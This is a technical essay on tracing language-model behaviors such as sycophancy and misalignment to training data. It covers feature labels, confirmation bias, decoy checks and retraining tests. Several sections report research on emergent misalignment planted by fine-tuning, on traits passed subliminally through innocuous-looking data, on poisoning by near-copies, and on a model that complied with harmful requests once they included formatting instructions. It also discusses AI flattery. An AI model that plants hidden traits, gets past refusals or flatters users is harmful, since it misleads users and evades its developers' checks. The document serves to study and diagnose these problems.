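$$\frac{P(\text{cause}\mid\text{fits})}{P(\text{not cause}\mid\text{fits})}=\frac{1}{49}\times\frac{P(\text{fits}\mid\text{cause})}{P(\text{fits}\mid\text{not cause})}$$

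If a developer would accept 90 percent of true causes but also 60 percent of other clusters, the ratio of these rates is 1.5, and acceptance raises the probability that a cluster is a true cause only from 2 to 3 percent. If the developer would accept just 5 percent of the other clusters, the probability rises to 27 percent. Most developers don't know what percentage of the other clusters they would accept, because they have never read labels for clusters they knew to be irrelevant.

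### Where expectations enter

A developer is likely to start by investigating a striking reply, which already suggests what sort of training data to look for. If five of the 20 texts at the top of a cluster contain flattery, the developer may then remember those five and forget the other 15. Nickerson describes experiments in which children and young adults remembered evidence as fitting their theories better than it had.

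A vague label leaves even more room for confirmation bias. "Emotional support" could explain why a model flatters people, but it could equally explain why it is patient or refuses to give medical advice.

Expectations also affect when a developer stops searching. A developer who expects sycophancy may suspect a bug if the top cluster is about tax forms, and try another layer of the network. If the cluster is about sycophantic advice, the developer will probably stop and write up the result, although the same bug could have produced it. Each new setting adds a comparison, which makes a fitting label more likely to turn up by chance.

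People also tend to test a guess only on cases that should confirm it. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "successive even numbers" and proposed more of the same, such as 8, 10, 12. Wason told them that each of these fit, because the rule was any three increasing numbers. Only six of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule.

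Someone who tests the feature labeled "references to coffee" only on texts about coffee won't learn that it also responds to "coffin". Such tests can show that a label is too broad, but not that it is too narrow.

### Language models that know what to look for

A language model usually writes the labels, and sometimes its instructions mention the behavior under study. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models from 2024 and 2025 on Wason's task. It tested three of them both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of eleven setups. In all eleven, the models proposed more triples that fit their current guess than triples that contradicted it. In the most lopsided setup, the model proposed about seven confirming triples for every contradicting one.

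Instructions to consider opposites or to track two complementary rules raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent, but according to the published results, these averages cover only the six setups with reasoning. In the other five, considering opposites raised the average from 19 to 25 percent, and tracking two rules lowered it to 13. Turning on reasoning also improved success without making the models test their guesses more critically, so confirmation bias can't be the only cause of their failures.

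*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents judged records of other agents' work. A note stating that a category was present in the record changed the verdict far more than a note asking the judge to check for it. The effect was larger when the note used "definitely" instead of "might", and when it claimed to come from an expert in the field. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about as little effect as irrelevant text of the same length. By analogy, telling a labeler "this feature made the model flatter people, so describe it" would be worse than telling it "check whether this feature relates to flattery".

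In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five models judged pairs of summaries written by the same language model. When labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older method, the judges shifted 29 to 51 percent of their probability to the verdict the labels favored, and essentially none the other way. The summaries came from the same source, so their quality can't explain the shift.

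These experiments tested judges and puzzle solvers, not models that label features. A labeler could be affected similarly, because it can write a plausible description without relying much on the evidence. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found signs that models asked to describe another model's activations draw on their own knowledge instead of those activations.

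Labels fit the expected explanation less neatly when the labeler doesn't know what the features are being used for. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looked up Neuronpedia's labels for features that had helped predict summary quality, which software had written from activating texts alone. Only a few labels related directly to judging summaries, the largest recognizable group was about numbers, and 36 percent concerned topics with no evident connection to evaluating text. A labeler who had been told that the features track quality might have labeled a feature for numbers "precise, well-supported claims".

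A direct test would take little work. A developer could have the same model label 100 features twice, mentioning the behavior in the instructions only the second time, and then score both sets of labels on new texts. If the second set mentions the behavior more often but predicts the features' activity no better, the instructions have biased the labels. Murray and colleagues' tool TURF already takes a similar precaution by hiding the failure from the model that describes the response.

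### The "evil" features

An experiment by Kowal and colleagues provides real labels for discussing this bias. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers to opinion questions. Half the answers were ordinary, and half were misaligned, with strong prejudice, invented statistics and conspiracy theories. When they asked the model how it would get revenge on someone, it recommended a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech laws.

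Kowal and colleagues then grouped the training texts by SAE feature and ranked the groups by their total influence. Ordinary influence functions, which target the words of the reply, put groups such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences at the top. Concept Influence, which targets a direction for "evil", gave the highest score to "assertions related to historical contexts of slavery and race relations". Conspiracy theories, apocalyptic themes, criminality and societal critique also ranked high. They judged this second list much more relevant to the misaligned behavior.

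Some of the evidence for this doesn't depend on how anyone reads the labels. The influence of the top Concept Influence groups came almost entirely from the misaligned half of the data. Removing the highest-ranked groups and retraining the model also reduced its evil score more than removing the groups ranked highest by ordinary influence functions.

Both results support the ranking more than the labels. The misaligned answers contained conspiracy theories and prejudiced claims about religious and national groups, so features for such subjects would probably be most active there, whether or not training on those subjects caused the model to recommend weapons. Any method that ranked the misaligned half higher would also do well in the removal test, even with meaningless labels. The test also didn't isolate slavery or any other single concept. The top 20 percent of the concepts covered about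 70 percent of the training examples. Since only half the examples were misaligned, at least 29 percent of the covered examples must have been ordinary answers.

The SAE came from a Gemma model, so its slavery feature is no evidence that Qwen learned such a concept or used it in its answer about revenge.

Kowal and colleagues also report that the slavery feature's Concept Influence score was nearly 2,000 times as high as the top feature's score under ordinary influence functions. This ratio means very little, because ordinary influence functions estimate a change in the loss on a reply, while Concept Influence estimates a change in activation along the direction v. Making v ten times as long would multiply every Concept Influence score by ten and raise the ratio to nearly 20,000, without changing the ranking or the model. A more informative comparison would divide each method's top score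 by its own median score.

That leaves the judgment that slavery and race relations belong with evil and legal terms don't. The label "slavery and race relations" would fit a school lesson on abolition as well as a racist claim. In an online summary of the work, Kowal and colleagues refer to "historical oppression", which sounds closer to evil than "race relations" does. If Concept Influence had ranked legal terms first, a reader could have pointed out that the model cites the law to make violence sound acceptable. A similar explanation would be harder to find for tax relief, so the judgment isn't arbitrary. But it is based on the labels for one reply, and the readers who made it knew which list came from the new method.

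The researchers warn that confirmation bias can arise when people read the most influential examples to find common features, and they propose SAE groups as an alternative. The groups save people from reading thousands of texts, but someone still has to interpret the labels.

### How well people read feature explanations

Kowal and colleagues cite two studies of image models in their warning. In one, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants saw images that strongly activated part of a network and chose which of two new images would also activate it. They were right 92 percent of the time with photographs as examples and 82 percent with synthetic images designed to activate that part as strongly as possible. Without examples, their accuracy was close to chance. Experts did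 no better than lay people, so experience with neural networks doesn't seem to help much.

These scores come from an easy version of the task, in which the new images had extremely high or low activations. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses on nine models and found accuracy of about 80 percent with photographs in the same setting. When they tested two of the models with images from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. People who can recognize a feature's most extreme images may therefore understand little about how it behaves on other images.

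People also find it hard to tell which parts of an image activate a unit. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants two copies of an image, each with a patch covering a different place, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. Participants were right 66 to 68 percent of the time with example images and 60 percent without any.

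Written labels have similar limits. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, had crowd workers mark which images matched a label, then compared their answers with the neuron's activity across all kinds of images. The average correlation was between 0.12 and 0.19 for the five labeling methods they tested. The correlations were low partly because the workers made mistakes about 13 percent of the time.

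A study of training records shows most clearly that a convincing explanation may not be useful. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes hypotheses generated about how a model changed while it learned the board game Diplomacy. Three developers of the training environment rated the hypotheses without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated 90 percent of those from a language model's summaries as helpful, and 85 percent of those from groups of SAE features.

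Then 32 other people tried to tell which of two excerpts came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis. Only one of the six summary hypotheses in this test improved their accuracy, compared with seven of the 12 from SAE features. These results are about what one would expect if the hypotheses made no difference, although one hypothesis raised accuracy by 52 percentage points. Another, about diplomacy in foreign languages, lowered it by 28 points, partly because some of the excerpts contained no foreign language. The figures for individual hypotheses are rough because there were only 277 responses for all 18.

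### Blind checks with decoys

A blind check keeps the reader from knowing which answer would support the explanation. *SAEExplainer* (2026) used one to compare labeling methods. Annotators saw a feature's label and two texts on similar subjects, and picked the one they thought activated the feature. They didn't know which method had produced the label, and the order was random. On 50 features, three annotators averaged 31 correct answers with Neuronpedia's labels and 43.67 with the best method's. Guessing would average 25.

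With ten such pairs, someone who guesses has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. One pattern has all ten right and ten patterns have nine right, so

$$P(\text{at least 9 of 10})=\frac{10+1}{1024}\approx 0.011$$

A score of nine or more out of ten therefore happens by chance about 1 percent of the time, eight or more about 5 percent, and seven or more about 17 percent. So a score of seven is weak evidence, even though it may feel like success.

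Ten pairs are also too few to reliably identify a good label. The table uses the accuracies from *SAEExplainer* and adds a longer test with a similar false-alarm rate.

| Accuracy on each pair | Chance of at least 9 of 10 | Chance of at least 28 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1% | 0.8% |
| 62% (Neuronpedia's labels) | 6% | 19% |
| 87% (best method) | 63% | more than 99% |

A label that people can apply with 87 percent accuracy would fail the short test more than a third of the time.

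The same design can test whether a list of features fits a behavior. For the "evil" answer, a developer could pair each of the ten highest-ranked features with a decoy that is active on about as many training texts but has almost no influence. For each pair, readers would see the answer and both labels, then choose the feature they think ranked high. The decoys should come from the same opinion data and be equally unpleasant, such as "religious extremism" or "political corruption". If the decoys were about cooking, readers could get all ten right by picking the more unpleasant label.

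If readers do no better than chance, they can't tell the top features from other features of the same dataset, and the list's apparent fit to evil came mostly from how people interpreted it. If they choose correctly nine times out of ten, the ranking matches what people associate with the answer. Even then, the readers' choices and the ranking could both reflect a resemblance between the texts and the answer, without the texts having caused the answer.

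The developer should also ask readers about each label separately, without saying that any are decoys, and record how often readers call each one a good explanation. The rate for decoys is the percentage missing from the odds calculation for flattery. That rate may be high, since Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in most of the sentence sets that came from random directions.

The 1 percent figure holds only if the pairs are independent. Ten features that all respond to race relations amount to little more than one feature, and three readers who judge the same ten pairs don't provide 30 separate tests. The person who hands out the pairs shouldn't know the answers either, and the developer should fix the number of pairs in advance. Otherwise a developer disappointed by seven out of ten can add pairs until the score looks better.

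## Testing a concept explanation by changing the data and retraining

Blind checks can't show whether a cluster's texts caused a behavior. To find out, a developer has to change the texts and retrain the model. If the explanation is that sycophantic advice caused a model's flattery, then the same model trained in the same way without that advice should flatter less.

### What the test compares

Let D be the training data, S the texts that the explanation blames, and B how often the trained model shows the behavior. Let R be a random set of texts as large as S. The quantity to estimate is

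$$\text{effect}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[B(D\setminus R)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[B(D\setminus S)\big]$$

Here D∖S is the data without S, and 𝔼 is the average over many training runs. A positive effect means that removing S reduces the behavior more than removing the same amount of data at random.

The comparison with random removal matters because training on less data can weaken a behavior by itself. In one experiment by Rosser and Lee, removing a random half of the data cut the share of misaligned answers from 18.7 to 13.9 percent, a 26 percent reduction. Removing the half with the highest influence scores cut it to 12.2 percent, a 35 percent reduction, which is only somewhat larger than the reduction from random removal.

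Removing random examples is still a lenient control for testing a concept. If S consists of flattering letters of advice, removing it removes advice as well as flattery. A stricter control would remove an equal number of letters that give advice without flattery.

One training run per condition is rarely enough, because the result also depends on the random starting values and the order of the texts. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models on each filtered dataset and asked each model 44 questions ten times. In one comparison, the share of misaligned answers fell from about 45 to 40 percent. With one model on each side, the standard error of that difference could be as high as 3.4 points from sampling answers alone, so a five-point drop would be weak evidence of an effect. With twelve on each side, it is at most about one point,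 plus any variation between training runs. Repeating some of the remaining texts so that every model trained for the same number of steps made almost no difference.

Rewriting training texts is a more specific change than deleting them. For example, Murray and colleagues cut a single phrase from Tülu 3's training examples. With preference data, a developer can also swap the accepted and rejected answers, which keeps the texts the same but reverses which answer the model is trained to prefer.

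### Filtering planted misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful examples, such as code with security holes, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. This effect, called emergent misalignment, makes a convenient test because researchers know which examples are bad. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and math solutions with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples with four attribution methods, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, retrained the model, and had a judge model score its answers for evil from 0 to 100.

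Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the score in every setting. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could make a model more evil than training on the full dataset. Training on all the insecure-code data produced an evil score of about 1, while training on the examples selected by influence produced scores around ten times as high.

Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The two faster methods, projection difference and the vector filter, did about as well as Concept Influence on medical advice and opinions, where the training texts resemble the test conversations. On the mathematics mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed to identify the harmful examples at all. This is expected, because the filter scores how strongly a text displays a concept, and a mathematical mistake doesn't look evil. The same weakness would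 affect any concept explanation that picks texts by their resemblance to the behavior.

The vector filter did best on OASST1, a real dataset of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When Kowal and colleagues trained on only the 5 percent of the data that the filter rated safest, the model still scored 67 for following instructions, and its evil score was 0.8. But all these evil scores are tiny on a scale of 100, and they generally rose with the amount of data, so part of the improvement may come from training on less data.

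### A harmful behavior nobody planted

The strongest success on real post-training data comes from Goodfire, where Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a flaw in OLMo 2 7B. After SFT, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied with many such requests when they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

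They used 150 prompts of this kind to find the average change in activations from a refusal to a harmful answer. Then they ranked about 378,000 DPO pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected answers matched the direction of that change. In the top pairs, the request was crude, explicit or mocking, often with detailed instructions on tone and format, and the accepted answer complied while the rejected one refused.

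Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest and repeating DPO reduced harmful answers to 120 other prompts by 63 percent, without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, instruction following or unnecessary refusals. With random removal as the control, this is good evidence that these pairs helped cause the behavior. Ranking the pairs with gradients or a language-model judge led to smaller reductions, although both methods did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge.

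Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the top 30,000 pairs reduced the behavior by 78 percent and slightly lowered mathematics performance. Swapping fixes the behavior better than filtering does, but it is a weaker test of whether the original pairs caused it. The swapped pairs teach the model to refuse, so harmful answers might have become rarer even if the original pairs had contributed nothing.

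The largest reduction, 84 percent, came from leaving out the answers of four of the 20 language models that had generated the data. This is also the least specific change, since it removes everything those four models wrote. The reduction could be due to their compliance with harmful requests, to some other feature of their answers, or to the smaller dataset. To show that compliance was responsible, one would also have to leave out other groups of four models and compare the results, preferably using groups that had contributed about as much data.

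Goodfire's researchers clustered prompts and training pairs, and two of the clusters were about harmful requests. The accepted answers complied in one cluster but refused in the other, and those refusals taught the opposite of what the model learned. A developer who labeled both clusters "harmful requests" and deleted them would have removed some of the data that discouraged compliance. The prompts in these clusters mixed plain requests with ones that had formatting instructions. The researchers don't claim that clustering alone would have led them to the original flaw.

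### Seven behaviors that mostly survived

Rosser and Lee tried the same approach on seven broader behaviors and mostly failed. The behaviors were using bold type and similar formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favoring the Chinese government's positions, validating feelings, and refusing harmful requests.

To keep costs down, the researchers used 1 percent of OLMo 3's SFT data and trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. They started from the mid-trained model. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and SFT that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. They tested each behavior with 100 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers.

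Except for refusal, the behaviors rarely declined more than they did after random removal. For the behavior of presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee also removed texts in many small steps, following a language-model judge's ranking. The behavior declined, but no faster than with random removal.

The one apparent exception was filtering the data with a probe for ethical frameworks, after which the model cited such frameworks much less. But this training run had barely turned the model into an assistant, and it scored like the starting model on all the other behaviors too. Measuring only the target behavior would have made the filtering look successful.

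Refusal passed the tests of both removing and adding data. Removing the texts that the probe or judge had ranked highest reduced it. It did not rise in a model trained only on coding problems, but it did when the top 25 percent of refusal texts were added to those problems. The other behaviors all appeared after training on coding problems alone, although bold type and validating feelings were less prominent.

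Poor attribution methods could have produced these failures, so Rosser and Lee tested the methods on a dataset where the cause was known. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used each method to choose 6,000 texts to remove.

| How they chose the 6,000 texts | Risky finance texts removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
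|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation comparison | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| Known source | 6,000 | 0.0% |

The judge and the probe can clearly detect an effect this large. The activation method removed fewer of the risky texts than influence functions did, yet left half as much misalignment. Sampling error in the 800 answers can't explain that gap, but differences between training runs might. If the gap is real, the risky texts removed by the two methods differed in how much they contributed to misalignment.

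This control leaves some doubt about the seven behaviors, because half of the planted dataset was harmful, whereas a real habit may come from a much smaller part of the data. Repeating the test with 1 percent harmful data would show whether the methods can find a weaker cause. The judge's instructions also suited some behaviors poorly. The judge had to ignore the topic of each text and look for indirect signals such as deference, compliance and avoiding disagreement, which have little to do with bold type. It may therefore have missed some of the most direct examples.

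The model's habit of validating feelings could have been tested more simply. Only around 50 of the training texts combine the word "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", so a text search could have found them all for removal without any attribution method. If the retrained model still told users that their feelings were valid, a poor ranking could not be the reason.

### Redundant texts or an existing habit

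One explanation for these failures is redundancy. Suppose 5,000 texts teach a habit, and a model trained on n of them shows it with probability 1 − e^(−n/500). With all 5,000, the model shows the habit practically every time. Removing half of them lowers the rate only to 99 percent, even though every text teaches the habit. The rate falls to 63 percent with 500 texts and 18 percent with 100. An influence function would also give each text a score near zero, because adding or removing one text barely changes the model's behavior.

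As an extreme case, *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites experiments in which a model kept its behavior even after retraining without the original examples, because an adversary had added copies or near-copies of them to the training data.

For most of the behaviors, Rosser and Lee favor the other explanation, that SFT only brings out an assistant persona the model already had. OLMo 3's mid-training data includes Tülu 3's SFT data, so the model had already seen many assistant-style answers.

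Rosser and Lee tested this by cutting off answers from OLMo 3's released SFT model just before the behavior appeared and having the starting model continue them. For most behaviors, the starting model continued much as the SFT model had. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, which SFT therefore seems to teach. Validating feelings was still hard to remove by filtering, so an existing persona can't be the whole explanation, and redundancy may account for the rest. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, when they started from an earlier version of the model, before mid-training.

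The study's size limits how far these results extend. Only 49 percent of the retrained model's answers were usable as assistant answers, compared with 98 percent for the released model, so some of the measured differences may reflect how well each model stayed on task. SFT could also introduce more habits of its own when it uses the full dataset and changes all the weights.

Other work supports the idea that later training data is often blamed for habits a model learned earlier. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy after each training stage of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. In all nine combinations of model and test, the score after SFT was at least 92 percent of the score after preference training, and preference training raised the score in only four. Even before SFT, the scores ranged from 41 to 78 percent. Deleting flattering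 DPO pairs from one of these models' data would therefore remove little sycophancy. Yang and colleagues also scored the training datasets along a sycophancy direction, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from SFT, though they note that these scores don't establish a cause.

Effects can also shrink during a single stage. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports removing data and retraining 48 times for each of four periods in which a model learned mathematics. The attribution scores predicted the results with a median correlation of 0.99 in three periods and 0.86 in the period when the model first began to give correct answers. But the effects varied 44 times less in the last period than in the first. The model already had the skill by then, and training usually takes smaller steps toward the end, so either could explain the difference. A developer who tests only the last part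 of the data might wrongly conclude that the skill didn't come from the data.

### When the concept is right but the texts differ

Even when a concept causes a behavior, its clearest examples may not be the most important ones. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on wrong or unsafe advice about careers, cars and education. After training on the career advice, about 45 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the texts barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 percent, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. All the texts were bad advice, so "bad advice" can't explain the difference.

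They compared influence scores with WildGuard, a model that classifies text as harmful or safe. Removing the career advice that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference. WildGuard may simply be poor at grading texts that are all harmful, so they repeated the experiment with a mixture of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for influence scores. Yet removing the fifth of the texts with the highest influence scores lowered misalignment slightly more than removing those WildGuard rated most harmful, even though it removed fewer examples of bad advice.

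Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing hypothesis about what makes some bad advice more influential. A language model rated the texts on qualities such as subtlety and potential harm. Influential texts tended to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong, but choosing texts by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence. The influence ranking passed a retraining test, but nobody can yet turn it into a concept explanation.

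The most influential texts also depend on the model. On car advice, rankings from most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, but on career and education advice some correlations were negative. Rankings from separate training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with another model's scores, they generally got weaker results than with OLMo's own. This is a reason to be cautious about concept groups taken from a different model, such as the Gemma features Kowal and colleagues used to explain Qwen.

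Attribution methods disagree even when they explain the same model. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on seven models and five tasks. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, embeddings from other models, or shared words. Rankings from different families had little in common, and this hardly depended on the model. They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two texts another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods came from the same family.

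Such disagreements arose, for example, because methods based on shared words often grouped texts that used the same prompt template. Some other methods grouped refusals of unsafe requests with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff, although the topics are unrelated.

Schoenegger and Roth did no retraining, so their results can't show which method is right. More than one could be useful, since two methods might choose different texts from a redundant set, and removing either selection might reduce the behavior equally. But a developer who tries twelve methods and reports the one with the most sensible cluster has again selected an explanation post hoc. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose a method because of the claim it supports.

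### Data with no visible trace of the behavior

Sometimes training data causes a behavior that none of its texts display. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions they could answer correctly, then pushed back with remarks such as "That's wrong!" OLMo 3 7B changed to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time after SFT and 32 percent of the time after DPO.

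This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that DPO raised one of OLMo 3's sycophancy scores only from 60.5 to 63.8 percent. That score also measures how often a model abandons a correct answer, but it uses mathematical and medical questions with four increasingly elaborate rebuttals, while Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with a single challenge. For Tülu 3, both groups found a slight decrease after DPO. The stage that appears responsible can therefore depend on the test, so a developer should choose a test before looking for a cause.

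Blank and colleagues searched OLMo 3's preference data for examples of a model giving in to a mistaken user and found none. Only eleven examples involved a user correcting a fact. Using Goodfire's probe method to remove up to 60,000 pairs had little effect. The increase in giving in came mainly from the half of the data in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every accepted answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the small one.

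They then swapped the accepted and rejected answers throughout this half of the data. The rate was 12 percent before DPO, 35 percent after training on the original order, and 0.6 percent after training on the swapped order. The data clearly affected the behavior, but an explanation such as "because the data contains sycophantic replies" would be false. The model seems to have learned from a difference between the two writers that is too faint to see in any one pair.

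Across 15 pairs of writers, the ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the trained models' rates. Larger models tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so the correlation alone can't show which difference matters.

A related effect is subliminal learning. In experiments that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025, a "teacher" model that had been told to love cats continued sequences of random-looking numbers. The researchers discarded anything except numbers and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often said cats. Because the training texts contained only numbers, even a very good labeler could not have known to mention cats in a label for them.

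*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains much of this with a single direction in the model's activations. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in that direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. The student learns a similar shift in order to predict those numbers, and the shift makes it talk about cats in conversation. Unrelated models represent concepts in different directions, which would explain why the effect rarely passes between them.

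The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. With LoRA, it was strongest when the trainable addition was of intermediate size. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. In one setup, a student with the same system prompt in training and testing mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers, up from about 9 percent before training. When the system prompt was empty in testing, the figure was 13 percent.

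This matters for retraining tests because Kowal, Paulo, Rosser and their colleagues all used LoRA to save time, and hidden transfer could be stronger in such small-scale tests than in the full training runs they approximate. Rosser and Lee mention hidden transfer as a possible reason why coding problems alone brought out so many habits, though they think an existing persona is a more likely explanation.

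Hidden traits can also come from ordinary preference data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) took 740,000 pairs from a public dataset and selected the 25,000 for which telling a small model to be extremely sycophantic most increased its preference for the accepted answer. Earlier work had found that pairs selected this way look unrelated to the instruction. But training on these pairs made models more sycophantic than training on a random selection, even when the models were unrelated to the one used to select the pairs. The same selection method had little effect on the OLMo 3 pairs that Blank and colleagues studied, perhaps because the signal there is spread so evenly that no subset stands out.

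Hu and colleagues also developed SALVE, a method that names such traits without interpreting the texts. It searches for an instruction that would make a model most likely to produce the training data. On number sequences from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 searches recovered an instruction that named the right animal. SALVE worked even on data from which the student model had learned no preference, so finding a trait in the data doesn't prove that a model learned it. The researchers tested SALVE only on data built to carry a hidden trait, and a recovered instruction may describe only the strongest effect in a mixed dataset.

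A trait can even pass to a student that trains only on its own writing, in which case it can't be attributed to another model's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students answered prompts and learned from a judge model's scores. The judge's hidden trait influenced which answers scored higher, and the students acquired it.

### What a failed test refutes

Suppose a developer removes a well-labeled cluster of sycophantic advice from the training data, retrains the model several times, and finds that it flatters users as much as it does after randomly chosen texts are removed. Then the model didn't need the cluster to flatter users, given the rest of its training data and the model it started from, and deleting the cluster won't fix the problem.

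Even that conclusion depends on how precise the test was. If the estimated effect is 1 percentage point with a 95 percent confidence interval from −5 to 7, the texts could still account for as much as 7 points of flattery. When researchers report a failed test only as "no significant difference", readers can't tell how large the effect could be.

The texts might also be enough to teach flattery on their own, even though the model would have learned it without them. The developer can check this by training a model on the cluster plus unrelated texts, as Rosser and Lee did with refusal.

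A failed test also doesn't rule out the concept as a cause, because the cluster may contain only some of the relevant texts. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) distinguishes removing the influence of particular examples from removing a behavior, and notes that the two are equivalent only if the examples include every training instance of the behavior. Examples found with a label that misses half of the sycophantic texts, or by searching only one training stage, don't meet that condition.

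Further experiments can narrow down the reason for a failure. The table shows the typical result of each experiment if one explanation accounted for all of the flattery.

| Experiment | Other texts teach flattery too | The model already had the habit | All the texts carry a faint trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the starting model to answer like an assistant | Little flattery | Flattery | Little flattery |
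| Train only on unrelated texts from the same dataset | Little flattery | Flattery | Flattery |
| Remove more and more sycophantic texts | Flattery drops when few are left | No faster drop than with random removal | No faster drop than with random removal |
| Have a different model rewrite every answer with the same content | Flattery remains | Flattery remains | Flattery changes |

Real cases can combine these explanations. Most of the behaviors Rosser and Lee studied fit the existing-habit explanation, while validating feelings seems more like something learned from many texts. OLMo 3's tendency to give in after DPO best fits the faint-trace explanation, since it changed so much when the two models that wrote the answers were swapped. For that behavior, the useful intervention is to choose different models to write the answers, which a developer would be unlikely to think of from a list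 of labeled clusters.
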